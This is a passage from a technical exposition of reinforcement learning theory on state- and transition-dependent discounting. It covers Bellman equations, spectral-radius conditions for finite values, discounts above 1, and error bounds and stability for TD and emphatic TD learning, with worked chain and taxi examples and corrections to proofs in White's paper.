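Milosevic and colleagues tested the second algorithm on simulated human bodies that learn to walk. On the largest body, which has 90 muscles, the learned gait matched human measurements by 62.9%, compared with 64.6% for an existing method made for this problem. The second algorithm reached its best result after 21 million steps, and the existing method after 90 million. These figures come from three runs and the best checkpoint of each method, and Milosevic and colleagues describe the measure of gait match as coarse.

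The approach works less well when the limit is a total budget. In a benchmark task where a simulated car has to press buttons, a version of the method either exceeded the budget or lost most of its reward. Suppose one policy always accumulates a total violation of 10, while another accumulates 0 in 90% of runs and 200 in the rest. If the budget allows an average of 15, the first policy meets it and the second, with an average of 20, doesn't. With λ = 0.1 and γ close to 1, however, the first survives with probability $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$ and the second with probability 0.90. Once a run has accumulated a large violation, its survival probability is already close to zero, so further violations make almost no difference. Enforcing a fixed budget within each run would require including the total so far in the state.

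## The Bellman equations and when values are finite

A Bellman equation expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it. The three equations for White's chain were an example. For the general form, we take the backward rule $G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma_{t+1} G_{t+1}$ and average over everything that can happen on the next step:

$$v_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} \Pr(s, a, s') \left[ r(s, a, s') + \gamma(s, a, s')\, v_\pi(s') \right]$$

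With a constant discount, we could move $\gamma$ outside the sum and multiply it by the average value of the next state. Here $\gamma$ has to stay inside the sum because it can differ for each next state.

Let $r_\pi(s)$ be the average next reward in state $s$, and recall the discounted transition matrix

$$P_{\pi,\gamma}(s, s') = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \Pr(s, a, s')\, \gamma(s, a, s')$$

The equations for all states then fit on one line:

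$$v_\pi = r_\pi + P_{\pi,\gamma}\, v_\pi$$

If the discount is constant, $P_{\pi,\gamma}$ is just $\gamma P_\pi$ and we get the textbook equation. For the chain with the 75% policy,

$$P_{\pi,\gamma} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.75 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0 & 0.75 \\ 0 & 0.25 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first two rows each add up to 1, and the third adds up to 0.25. The missing 0.75 is the probability that an attempt in $s_3$ ends on the next step.

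If we keep replacing $v_\pi$ on the right by the whole right-hand side, we get

$$v_\pi = r_\pi + P_{\pi,\gamma}\, r_\pi + P_{\pi,\gamma}^2\, r_\pi + \cdots = (I - P_{\pi,\gamma})^{-1} r_\pi$$

provided the sum converges. Here $I$ is the identity matrix. The entry of $P_{\pi,\gamma}^k$ for $s$ and $s'$ is the probability of being in $s'$ after $k$ steps from $s$, with each route weighted by the product of its discounts. In the chain, the first row of the inverse is 52/27, 48/27 and 36/27. These are the average numbers of visits to $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ in one attempt, and since each visit costs 1, they add up to the 136/27 we found before.

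### Action values and optimal values

The action value $q_\pi(s, a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards:

$$q_\pi(s, a) = \sum_{s'} \Pr(s, a, s') \left[ r(s, a, s') + \gamma(s, a, s') \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, q_\pi(s', a') \right]$$

Under the 75% policy, going right in $s_2$ is worth $-1 + v(s_3) \approx -2.93$, and going left is worth $-1 + v(s_1) \approx -6.04$. In $s_3$, going right is worth exactly −1 because that transition has a discount of zero, and going left is worth about −4.70.

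For the best policy, we replace the average over actions with a maximum:

$$v_*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} \Pr(s, a, s') \left[ r(s, a, s') + \gamma(s, a, s')\, v_*(s') \right]$$

$$q_*(s, a) = \sum_{s'} \Pr(s, a, s') \left[ r(s, a, s') + \gamma(s, a, s') \max_{a'} q_*(s', a') \right]$$

The values −3, −2 and −1 solve the first of these equations for the chain. The discount now also affects which action is best. Two actions that lead to the same state for the same reward can differ in value if only one of them ends the return.

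Chen and Allen (2025), in *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning*, also let the rewards, probabilities and discounts change with time. Their equations have the same form, except that the value at time $t$ depends on a separate value function for time $t+1$. A 50-step task then needs no step counter in the state, but the learner has to keep 50 sets of values, so it stores about as many values as it would with the counter.

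### When there is one finite solution

The sum above converges if the spectral radius of $P_{\pi,\gamma}$ is below 1. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value among a matrix's eigenvalues, and it gives the long-run rate at which the powers of the matrix grow or shrink. When it is below 1, the powers shrink to zero, so the Bellman equation has exactly one solution, which is the expected return. For a constant discount $\gamma$, the spectral radius is $\gamma$.

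Computing eigenvalues isn't always necessary. *Dynamic Programming* proves that the spectral radius is below 1 exactly when there is some number of steps $k$ for which the expected product of the first $k$ discounts is below 1 from every starting state. These expected products are the row sums of $P_{\pi,\gamma}^k$. For the chain they are:

| Steps | From $s_1$ | From $s_2$ | From $s_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
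| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.11 |

All three are below 1 after three steps, so the values are finite. The discounts here are all 0 or 1, so the table also shows the probability that an attempt is still going. The spectral radius is about 0.69, so in the long run each step leaves about 69% of the remaining attempts unfinished.

If we compute the values by repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, a constant discount of 0.9 shrinks the largest error by at least 10% on every sweep. In the chain, the table shows that the largest error is guaranteed to have shrunk only after the third sweep. A learner that approximates values needs a guarantee that the error shrinks on every step, measured in a suitably weighted norm, and the spectral radius alone doesn't provide one.

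If the spectral radius is 1, the return can be finite even though the Bellman equation does not determine it. The textbook's absorbing state has this problem in an undiscounted task, so the episodic pseudocode has to set the value of a terminal state to 0 explicitly. The non-accepting state in Xuan and colleagues' example has the same problem.

### White's condition on the policy

For prediction, White assumes (A3) that the policy has a positive probability of taking at least one transition whose discount is below 1, even if that discount is 0.99. In Lemma 3, she concludes that the spectral radius of $P_{\pi,\gamma}$ is then below 1.

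The lemma is easy to prove if the policy can get from every state to every other (irreducibility). Suppose there are $n$ states and the discounted transition starts in state $x$. From any state, the policy can reach $x$ in at most $n-1$ steps and then take the discounted transition, so it has a positive probability of taking that transition within $n$ steps. The product of the discounts is below 1 on those runs and at most 1 on all others, so the expected product over $n$ steps is below 1 from every state. Let $c$ be the largest of these $n$ expected products. Over $kn$ steps the expected product is at most $c^k$, which goes to zero as $k$ grows.

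White's printed proof is different, and one step is wrong. She starts from the undiscounted matrix $P_\pi$, whose spectral radius is 1, lowers its entries one at a time, and argues that the first reduction pushes the spectral radius below 1. For this she needs $x^\top P_\pi x \le 1$, where $x$ is the unit-length top eigenvector of the reduced matrix, and she cites the Courant–Fischer–Weyl min-max principle. That principle holds for symmetric matrices, and transition matrices are rarely symmetric. Suppose there are two states, and from either one the agent moves to the first with probability 0.9 and to the second with probability 0.1. If we lower the 0.9 in the second row to 0.4, the top eigenvector is about (0.904, 0.427) and $x^\top P_\pi x$ is about 1.14. The spectral radius of the reduced matrix is still below 1, at about 0.947. The lemma still holds, and the Perron–Frobenius theorem,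 which White uses elsewhere in the same proof, could also replace the faulty argument.

Irreducibility matters more. White's stated assumptions require only a unique stationary distribution, which she says would typically come from an ergodic chain, but her proof also assumes irreducibility. Suppose a robot walks down a corridor into a room and never leaves. The step into the room has a discount of 0.5, and every step inside has a discount of 1 and a reward of 1. The stationary distribution is unique because the robot ends up spending all its time in the room. The policy takes a discounted transition, but only once, so the value is infinite. The discounted transition has to be somewhere the agent keeps returning. For discounts between 0 and 1, the exact condition for finite values is that the policy can still reach a transition with a discount below 1 from every state.

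The condition does not determine how large the values are. If we change the discount at the chain's goal from 0 to 0.99, each attempt still contributes −136/27 on average, but the next attempt is now weighted by 0.99. The value of $s_1$ becomes $-(136/27)/0.01$, or about −504.

### Control, where the agent can avoid the discount

In prediction we can check the one policy we are evaluating, but in control the agent searches through many policies, and some of them may avoid every discounted transition. In the chain, for example, an agent that always goes left stays in $s_1$ forever with a discount of 1.

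The smallest example has one state and two actions. Staying has a reward of 0 and a discount of 1, while exiting has a reward of −1 and a discount of 0. The optimality equation is

$$v = \max(v,\, -1)$$

and every number from −1 upwards solves it. If we compute the value by repeated sweeps, the answer depends on the starting guess: −5 leads to −1, 0 stays at 0, and 7 stays at 7. The best return is really 0, which the agent gets by never exiting. The best return for an agent that does eventually exit is −1.

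A small change in the reward for staying changes the picture completely:

| Reward for staying | Solutions | Best return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | none | infinite |
| 0 | every $v \ge -1$ | 0 |
| −0.01 | only $v = -1$ | −1 |

The remedies come from the theory of stochastic shortest paths, in which an agent tries to reach a final state at the lowest expected cost. *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2017) notes that discounted problems are a special case. To translate a discounted problem, we send the missing probability in each row of $P_{\pi,\gamma}$ to the final state. A policy is "proper" if it is certain to reach that state eventually.

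*Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments* (2022) describes a common remedy, which is to assume that every cost is at least some positive minimum. A policy that isn't proper then has infinite cost from at least one state, so it can't be optimal. The paper adds that zero-cost loops may be unrealistic, since actions usually have a small cost. White's chain satisfies the assumption because its reward is −1 per step.

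Bertsekas (2016), in *Affine Monotonic and Risk-Sensitive Models in Dynamic Programming*, proves a more general version and names discounts that depend on the state and action as a special case. He assumes that no cost is negative, which in our terms means that no reward is positive. He calls a policy contractive if its version of $P_{\pi,\gamma}$ has a spectral radius below 1. For a finite set of actions, two conditions are then enough:

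- At least one policy is contractive.
- Every policy that isn't contractive accumulates an infinite cost from at least one state.

The optimality equation, written in terms of costs, then has exactly one finite non-negative solution, and sweeps converge to it from any non-negative starting guess. Policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, also works if it starts from a contractive policy. Some costs can be 0, as long as the agent can't loop through them forever. The solution is unique because any finite solution is an upper bound on the total cost of the policy that picks the minimizing actions, so that policy has finite cost and must be contractive.

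When the second condition fails, as in the stay-or-exit example, Bertsekas adds a small cost δ to every action. The equation becomes $v = \max(v - \delta,\, -1 - \delta)$, whose only solution is $-1-\delta$, which approaches −1 as δ shrinks to 0. He proves that the limit is always the best result achievable with contractive policies, and that it is the largest solution of the original equation in terms of costs, or the smallest in terms of rewards.

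We could also have fixed the example by lowering the discount for staying from 1 to 0.99. The equation $v = \max(0.99\, v,\, -1)$ also has a single solution, but it is 0. Both changes are tiny and restore uniqueness, but the agent exits with the extra cost and stays forever with the lower discount, so a designer shouldn't treat either as a harmless technical fix. The extra cost is right if the agent is supposed to finish, and the lower discount is right if waiting is acceptable.

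A stricter approach is to require a spectral radius below 1 for every policy. Under this assumption, *Dynamic Programming* proves that the optimality equation has one solution, that at least one optimal policy exists, and that a policy is optimal exactly when it picks the maximizing actions for that solution. Rewards can have any sign. The theorem doesn't cover the three-state chain, because the policy of always going left violates the assumption. I would use Bertsekas's conditions for tasks like the chain and the taxi, where no reward is positive. If rewards can be positive, it is safer to choose discounts so that no policy can avoid discounting forever.

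### Discounts above 1

Values can be finite even when some discounts exceed 1, as long as the product of the discounts shrinks in the long run. White caps her discounts at 1, but Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, uses axioms about preferences to derive discounts that may exceed 1.

Suppose an agent moves back and forth between states A and B with a reward of 1 on every step. The discount is 1.2 on the way from A to B and 0.5 on the way back:

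$$v(A) = 1 + 1.2\, v(B) \qquad\qquad v(B) = 1 + 0.5\, v(A)$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives $v(A) = 2.2 + 0.6\, v(A)$, so $v(A) = 5.5$ and $v(B) = 3.75$. One round trip multiplies later rewards by 1.2 · 0.5 = 0.6, so the spectral radius is $\sqrt{0.6}$, or about 0.77. An error of 1 in both states becomes 1.2 in A and 0.5 in B after one sweep, and 0.6 in both after two.

If the second discount is 0.9, a round trip multiplies later rewards by 1.08 and the true values are infinite. The equations still have a unique solution, −27.5 for A and −23.75 for B. A program that solves the linear system without checking the spectral radius would return these negative values for an agent that receives 1 on every step. *Dynamic Programming* proves that, if all rewards are positive, the equations have a unique solution with only positive values exactly when the spectral radius is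 below 1, so a warning sign of this kind always appears if the radius is 1 or more. The book's inventory program therefore tests the spectral radius first.

Economists need discounts above 1 when interest rates are negative, because a payment due in one period is worth $1/(1+r)$ today at an interest rate of $r$. In *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting*, Stachurski and Zhang (2019) replace the usual requirement of a discount below 1 with "eventual discounting", which requires the expected product of the discounts over some fixed number of periods to be below 1 from every starting state. They prove that this is equivalent to a spectral radius below 1, and that the standard results follow: an optimal policy exists, the optimality equation has one bounded continuous solution, and both repeated sweeps and policy iteration find it. In many cases the condition is also necessary.

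One example comes from a model of government spending in which the discount starts at 1.02. In each period it stays there with probability $p$ and otherwise drops permanently to a value below 1. The condition reduces to $1.02\,p < 1$, so values are finite when $p$ is below about 0.98. The model uses $p$ up to 0.82. In another example, from research on interest-rate policy, the discount moves between about 0.95 and 1.04. The spectral radius is 0.9996, so the condition is met, but only narrowly. At that rate, 1,000 periods reduce the weight of later rewards by only about a third.

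An average discount below 1 doesn't guarantee finite values. Suppose the discount is 1.1 in good times and 0.8 in bad times, and both are equally common, so the average is 0.95. If each period is independent of the last, the spectral radius is also 0.95. If good and bad times each continue with probability 0.8, the spectral radius rises to 0.98. With probability 0.9 it is 1.02, so constant positive rewards have an infinite value. This happens because long runs of 1.1 raise the expected product more than equally long runs of 0.8 lower it. Stachurski and Zhang also find that greater persistence and greater volatility both raise the spectral radius in their models, and that each strengthens the effect of the other.

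*Perov's Contraction Principle and Dynamic Programming with Stochastic Discounting* (2021) reaches similar results for discounts driven by a finite Markov chain, but tracks a separate error for each state of that chain instead of a single largest error. This helps in the two-state cycle, where the largest error grows on the first sweep but the matrix that maps the two old errors to the two new ones already has a spectral radius below 1.

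In Stachurski and Zhang's theory, the discount follows a process that the agent can't influence. White's discounts depend on the action, so an agent could choose actions with large discounts. If we let the agent in the two-state cycle also stay in A with a reward of 1 and a discount of 1.2, it can make its return infinite by never leaving. *Dynamic Programming*, which Stachurski wrote with Thomas Sargent, also lets the discount depend on the action, so it requires every policy to satisfy the spectral-radius condition.

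Chen and Allen also allow discounts above 1, but under a much stricter condition. They take the largest discount anywhere in the environment at each time step and require the product of these maxima over time to approach 0. If the discounts don't change with time, they must all be below 1. The condition therefore rules out the two-state cycle, where the largest discount is always 1.2, and White's chain, where it is always 1. A discount can exceed 1 only at particular times, and the maxima at other times must be small enough to bring the product to 0.

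## Error bounds and convergence with linear function approximation

A learner with fewer weights than states usually can't represent the exact values. With linear approximation, its estimate for state $s$ is $x(s)^\top w$, where $x(s)$ is the vector of the state's features and $w$ is the vector of adjustable weights. We want to know whether the weights converge and how far the estimates end up from the true values.

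In the three-state chain, the true values are −3, −2 and −1 for an agent that always goes right. If all three states share one estimate $w$, the mean squared error is smallest at $w = -2$. Temporal-difference (TD) learning moves each estimate towards the next reward plus the discounted estimate of the next state. It settles at $w = -3$, where the corrections from the three states sum to zero. In $s_1$ and $s_2$ the target is $-1 + w$, so the correction is always −1. In $s_3$ the zero discount makes the target −1, so the correction is $-1 - w$. The root-mean-square error at $w = -3$ is 1.29, compared with 0.82 for the best estimate, a ratio of 1.58. An error bound limits this ratio for every choice of features.

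### The trace parameter

The parameter $\lambda$, from 0 to 1, controls how much the learner relies on its own estimates. If $v$ is the vector of current estimates, the expected target $v_\lambda$ satisfies

$$v_\lambda = r_\pi + P_{\pi,\gamma}\left[(1-\lambda)\, v + \lambda\, v_\lambda\right]$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the learner bootstraps fully after one step, which is TD(0), and with $\lambda = 1$ its target is the actual return. On the chain, the shared estimate settles at −3 with $\lambda = 0$, −2.43 with $\lambda = 0.5$ and −2 with $\lambda = 1$. A high $\lambda$ usually makes the targets noisier, so choosing $\lambda$ involves a compromise.

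Solving for $v_\lambda$ gives the operator $T^{(\lambda)} v = r_\pi^\lambda + P_\pi^\lambda v$, where $r_\pi^\lambda = (I - \lambda P_{\pi,\gamma})^{-1} r_\pi$ and

$$P_\pi^\lambda = (1-\lambda)\left(P_{\pi,\gamma} + \lambda P_{\pi,\gamma}^2 + \lambda^2 P_{\pi,\gamma}^3 + \cdots\right)$$

The entry of $P_\pi^\lambda$ for states $s$ and $s'$ measures how strongly the target for $s$ depends on the current estimate for $s'$. *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning* interprets this entry as a probability. Suppose a run can end on each step either by termination, with a chance set by the discount, or by bootstrapping, with a chance set by $\lambda$. The entry is then the probability that a run from $s$ ends by bootstrapping in $s'$. The true values satisfy $v = T^{(\lambda)} v$ for every $\lambda$, so $\lambda$ changes the solution only when the learner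 has to approximate the values.

### The error bound

To measure errors, we give each state a weight $d(s)$ and define the weighted norm

$$\|v\|_D = \sqrt{\sum_s d(s)\, v(s)^2}$$

When a learner follows the policy it evaluates, the natural weight for each state is the long-run share of steps spent there. The projection $\Pi_D$ replaces any value function with the closest one, under these weights, that the features can represent. TD learning is meant to find estimates that satisfy $v = \Pi_D T^{(\lambda)} v$.

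Let $s_D$ be the largest factor by which $P_\pi^\lambda$ can stretch a vector in this norm. It is the largest singular value of $D^{1/2} P_\pi^\lambda D^{-1/2}$, where $D$ has the weights on its diagonal. (White's paper prints the second exponent without its minus sign.) Theorem 1 in that paper shows that if $s_D < 1$, then

$$\|v - v_\pi\|_D \le \frac{1}{1-s_D}\, \|\Pi_D v_\pi - v_\pi\|_D$$

The right-hand norm is the best error the features allow. The proof splits the learner's error in two:

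$$\|v - v_\pi\|_D \le \|v - \Pi_D v_\pi\|_D + \|\Pi_D v_\pi - v_\pi\|_D$$

The projection of $T^{(\lambda)} v$ is $v$, and the projection of $T^{(\lambda)} v_\pi$ is $\Pi_D v_\pi$. Projecting can't increase the distance between two vectors, and $T^{(\lambda)}$ multiplies it by at most $s_D$, so the first term is at most $s_D \|v - v_\pi\|_D$. Moving this bound to the left side of the inequality gives the theorem.

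With a constant discount and the stationary weights, $s_D$ is at most $\gamma(1-\lambda)/(1-\gamma\lambda)$. Substituting this gives the factor that Tsitsiklis and Van Roy found in 1997:

$$\frac{1}{1-s_D} \le \frac{1-\gamma\lambda}{1-\gamma}$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ this is 100 for $\lambda = 0$, about 11 for $\lambda = 0.9$ and about 2 for $\lambda = 0.99$.

We can reduce the factor because the two parts of the error are orthogonal in the weighted norm, which lets us use Pythagoras's theorem instead of adding their lengths. The factor becomes $1/\sqrt{1-s_D^2}$, which is about 7 instead of 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0$.

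### Values of the bound in the taxi domain

When discounts vary, $s_D$ has no simple formula, so White computed it for a taxi that acts at random. In some versions, she added terminations so that either at least one path or every path from 1% or 10% of the states ended within five steps.

| λ | Episodic taxi | Constant 0.99 | 1% of states, one path | 10% of states, one path | 1% of states, every path | 10% of states, every path |
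|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.989 | 0.990 | 0.989 | 0.987 | 0.978 | 0.898 |
| 0.5 | 0.979 | 0.980 | 0.978 | 0.975 | 0.956 | 0.815 |
| 0.9 | 0.903 | 0.908 | 0.898 | 0.887 | 0.813 | 0.468 |
| 0.99 | 0.483 | 0.497 | 0.467 | 0.439 | 0.304 | 0.081 |
| 0.999 | 0.086 | 0.090 | 0.086 | 0.086 | 0.042 | 0.009 |

Raising $\lambda$ has the largest effect. For the episodic taxi, the factor in Theorem 1 falls from about 91 at $\lambda = 0$ to 1.09 at $\lambda = 0.999$. Hard and soft termination at the pickup gave exactly the same $s_D$, probably because a taxi that acts at random rarely picks anyone up.

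White describes the values with added terminations as similar, but small differences near 1 have a large effect on the factor. At $\lambda = 0$, going from 0.989 to 0.898 reduces it from about 91 to 10. The table also omits the hardest case, in which the discount is 1 until the episode ends, as in many episodic tasks. The taxi's ordinary transitions have a discount of 0.99, which already keeps $s_D$ at or below 0.99.

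### An undiscounted episode where the bound is empty

Theorem 1 assumes that $s_D$ is below 1. White's Lemma 1 is meant to guarantee this for the stationary weights, given her assumption A3 that the policy takes at least one transition with a discount below 1. The chain is a counterexample. If the agent always goes right and $\lambda = 0$, then

$$P_\pi^\lambda = P_{\pi,\gamma} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

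and each state has a weight of 1/3. This matrix turns the vector (0, 1, 0) into (1, 0, 0), which has the same length. No vector gets longer, so $s_D$ is exactly 1 and the factor $1/(1-s_D)$ is infinite. With the norm formula as printed, $s_D$ would come out as 1/3 and the problem would not show.

The error is in the step where the proof takes some number $c < 1$ with

$$\sum_s d(s)\, P_{\pi,\gamma}(s, s') \le c\, d(s') \quad \text{for every } s'$$

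The left side is the flow into $s'$ after discounting, so the inequality requires some discounting on entry to every state. A3 provides it on only one transition. In the chain, the flow into $s_2$ is 1/3 both before and after discounting.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Under the 75% policy, entries to $s_2$ and $s_3$ are still undiscounted, but $s_D$ is about 0.914, which gives a factor of about 12. A positive constant $\lambda$ also solves the problem if the agent can reach every state from every other under the policy. $P_\pi^\lambda$ is then a weighted average of the powers of $P_{\pi,\gamma}$. None of these powers has a norm above 1, and the later ones shrink to zero, so the average has a norm below 1. For the agent that always goes right, $\lambda = 0.1$ gives an $s_D$ of 0.946 and $\lambda = 0.5$ gives 0.640.

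Another remedy is to keep all discounts below some $\beta < 1$. *AdaGamma* (2026) proves that with state-dependent discounts bounded this way, $n$ sweeps multiply the largest error by at most $\beta^n$. This remedy excludes undiscounted episodes, and the error bound gets worse as $\beta$ approaches 1. If we lower the chain's discounts before the goal from 1 to 0.99, the factor falls from infinity to 100, but the shared estimate moves only from −3 to −2.94.

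White also uses $1/(1-s_D)$ to extend Tagorti and Scherrer's convergence rate for least-squares learning to episodic tasks. That extension has the same gap at $\lambda = 0$.

### Why TD(0) is still stable on the chain

An infinite factor doesn't mean that learning fails. On average, a TD update with step size $\alpha$ changes the weights by $\alpha(b - Aw)$, where $b = X^\top D\, r_\pi^\lambda$ and

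$$A = X^\top D\,(I - P_\pi^\lambda)\, X$$

Each row of $X$ contains one state's features. If $A$ is positive definite, meaning that $y^\top A y > 0$ for every nonzero $y$, the weights converge to a single solution when the step sizes are small enough. $A$ is positive definite for any linearly independent features if $D(I - P_\pi^\lambda)$ is positive definite.

For the chain at $\lambda = 0$, adding three times this matrix to its transpose gives

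$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & 0 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 \\ 0 & -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the first and third rows, the diagonal entry exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries. In the second row, the two are equal. *On Convergence of Emphatic Temporal-Difference Learning* (Yu, 2015) uses a theorem that covers this case. A symmetric matrix with a positive diagonal is positive definite if the diagonal entry is at least this sum in every row and greater in at least one, and the nonzero entries connect all the states. TD(0) is therefore stable on the chain. The smallest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of $I - P_{\pi,\gamma}$ is $1 - \sqrt{2}/2$, or about 0.29.

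The argument extends beyond the chain. With stationary weights and discounts of at most 1, every row meets the requirement, because discounting can only reduce the flow into or out of a state. If the policy connects all the states, one transition with a discount below 1 is enough to make TD(0) stable. A3 therefore guarantees stability here, although it is too weak for Lemma 1.

We can also get a finite error bound for the chain from the eigenvalue. Let $e = v - v_\pi$ be the learner's error and $u = \Pi_D v_\pi - v_\pi$ the best achievable one. At the TD solution, the vector $(I - P_{\pi,\gamma})\,e$ is at right angles to everything the features can represent, including $e - u$. Therefore

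$$0.29\, \|e\|_D^2 \le e^\top D (I - P_{\pi,\gamma})\, e = u^\top D (I - P_{\pi,\gamma})\, e \le 1.80\, \|u\|_D\, \|e\|_D$$

where 1.80 is the largest singular value of $I - P_{\pi,\gamma}$. The error is at most about 6.2 times the best achievable for any features.

### Emphatic weighting

Off-policy learning, where the agent follows one policy and evaluates another, can be unstable. *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning* shows this with two states and one weight $\theta$. The states' estimated values are $\theta$ and $2\theta$, every reward is 0, and the discount is 0.9, so the correct weight is 0. The policy under evaluation always goes right, which leads to the second state and stays there. The agent goes left or right with equal probability, so it spends half its time in each state, and it learns only from its steps to the right. With $\theta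 = 10$ and a step size of 0.1, a step right from the first state raises $\theta$ by 1.6, and a step right from the second lowers it by 0.8. These steps are equally common, so $\theta$ grows without limit.

The first state's estimate depends on the second's, but the learner doesn't correct the second often enough. Emphatic TD learning gives a state extra weight when other estimates depend on it. The weights $m$ satisfy

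$$m(s') = d(s')\, i(s') + \sum_s m(s)\, P_\pi^\lambda(s, s')$$

where $d$ is now the long-run share of steps under the policy that the agent follows. Each state starts with its own share times the interest in it, then inherits weight from the states that bootstrap from it. In the example, the weights are 0.5 and 9.5 instead of 0.5 and 0.5. $A$ is a single number here, and it rises from −0.2 to 3.4, so the learner becomes stable.

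Emphasis also changes on-policy learning. For the agent that always goes right in the chain, with $\lambda = 0$ and an interest of 1 everywhere, the weights are 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The weight of $s_1$ carries over to $s_2$, and that of $s_2$ to $s_3$, but the zero discount at the goal stops the weight of $s_3$ from carrying over to $s_1$. The shared estimate now settles at −2, the best value under the stationary weights. With one shared estimate and an interest of 1 everywhere, emphatic TD always finds the average of the true values under the stationary weights.

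White's Theorem 3 proves that $A$ is positive definite under emphatic weighting, for any transition-based discount that satisfies her assumptions and even if $\lambda$ varies between transitions. If $M$ has the weights $m$ on its diagonal, the key step is to add up the columns of $M(I - P_\pi^\lambda)$:

$$m^\top (I - P_\pi^\lambda) = (d \circ i)^\top$$

The right side is each state's share of steps times its interest, so it is positive if the interest is. The row sums can't be negative, so every row of the symmetric matrix has a positive sum. White also uses an argument from Yu to allow an interest of 0 in some states if the features of the remaining states are rich enough.

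#### The bound under emphatic weighting

Lemma 1 also covers emphatic weighting, and there its proof works if the interest is positive everywhere. It extends *Emphatic TD Bellman Operator is a Contraction* (2015), which assumed a constant discount and a constant $\lambda$. The steps of the proof lead to

$$s_M \le \sqrt{1 - \min_s \frac{d(s)\, i(s)}{m(s)}}$$

where $s_M$ is the stretching factor under the emphatic weights. For the chain, the smallest ratio is 1/3, so the bound is $\sqrt{2/3} \approx 0.82$, which is also the exact value. The error is then at most 5.4 times the best achievable by Theorem 1, or 1.7 times by the Pythagorean version. Both errors use the emphatic weights, so the result isn't directly comparable with the bound of 6.2 under stationary weights.

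Longer episodes weaken the guarantee. If the chain had 100 states, the last state would receive weight from the 99 others, and $s_M$ would be $\sqrt{0.99} \approx 0.995$. Theorem 1 would then give a factor of about 200, and the Pythagorean version would give 10.

The lemma also fails when the interest can be 0. With an interest of 1 in $s_1$ and 0 elsewhere, the chain's emphatic weights are all 1/3, which are the stationary weights, and the norm is 1. The proof excludes the vectors that cause this failure by assuming that the features can't represent them, but Theorem 1 applies the norm to the learner's error, which the features usually can't represent either. Stability under Theorem 3 doesn't depend on this step.

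#### Convergence and variance

A positive definite $A$ ensures that the average update converges, but a real learner takes noisy steps. Yu proves that emphatic TD converges with probability 1 for discounts on states, given three main conditions:

- The return under the policy being evaluated is certain to terminate eventually.
- The agent's behaviour reaches every state from every other and tries every action that the evaluated policy might take.
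- The step sizes shrink roughly as $1/t$.

*The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (2024) later simplified the proof considerably. The hypothetical states of Theorem 2 should extend the result to transition-based discounts. Those states make the chain periodic, which is allowed because Yu doesn't require the chain to be aperiodic.

Convergence can still be slow because off-policy emphasis can fluctuate widely. In the two-state example, each step right doubles the weight carried forward, to compensate for the agent taking that action only half the time, and the discount then multiplies it by 0.9. After $t$ steps right, an initial weight of 1 becomes $1.8^t$. The probability of taking $t$ steps right in a row is $0.5^t$, so the mean shrinks as $0.9^t$ while the variance grows as $1.62^t$. In *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy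 Temporal-Difference Learning*, most of the 50 simulated runs quickly approached the correct weight, but a few jumped far away before returning. A discount of 0 stops this growth by setting the carried weight to 0. In a version of the problem with regular terminations, the emphatic learner converged reliably, while ordinary TD still diverged.

*A First Empirical Study of Emphatic Temporal Difference Learning* (Ghiassian, Rafiee and Sutton, 2017) compared ordinary and emphatic TD on a simulated car that must reach the top of a hill. The reward was −1 per step, with no discount before the goal and $\lambda = 0$, a setting in which the stationary bound can be vacuous. In the on-policy experiment, ordinary TD settled, as the stability argument predicts. Its error fell to a low level and then rose, while emphatic TD's error fell steadily and ended lower. When the car took a random action 10% of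 the time, emphatic TD again ended with the lower error, but it needed step sizes of around $10^{-7}$ and learned much more slowly.

### When λ depends on the state

Off-policy learners sometimes vary $\lambda$ to control their variance. For example, *On Generalized Bellman Equations and Temporal-Difference Learning* (Yu, Mahmood and Sutton, 2018) lowers $\lambda$ whenever the eligibility traces would otherwise grow too large. But with ordinary weighting, varying $\lambda$ can cause instability even on-policy.

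White gives an example with two states, where every step leads to either state with probability 0.5. The discount is always 0.99, and $\lambda$ is 0.9 on entering $s_1$ and 0 on entering $s_2$. The matrix is then

$$P_\pi^\lambda = \begin{pmatrix} 0.089 & 0.893 \\ 0.089 & 0.893 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix has a spectral radius of about 0.98, so repeated sweeps with exact values still converge. But its norm is about 1.27, so Theorem 1 doesn't apply. For example, an error of 1 in $s_2$ alone becomes an error of 0.893 in both states, which is larger in the weighted norm. White also derives a general upper bound on this norm and reports its value here as 1.11, but her formula gives $0.99/(1-0.891) \approx 9.1$.

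TD($\lambda$) can also diverge in this example, where the bound fails. If the two states have a single feature with values 1 and 2, $A$ is about −0.31 and TD($\lambda$) diverges. Over 90% of the bootstrapping uses the estimate for $s_2$, but only half the updates correct it. The same mismatch causes the divergence in the off-policy example, although here the agent follows the policy it evaluates.

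Sutton and Barto point out that TD($\lambda$) is guaranteed to converge only when $\lambda$ is constant, and they refer to a counterexample by Yu that Ghiassian and colleagues published. An agent alternates between two states with a discount of 0.95. The features are (3, 1) and (1, 1), and $\lambda$ is 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, so all the bootstrapping uses the first state's estimated value. Both eigenvalues of $A$ have negative real parts, so the weights diverge. Limited capacity doesn't cause the divergence, because the learner's two weights can represent the true values of both states exactly.

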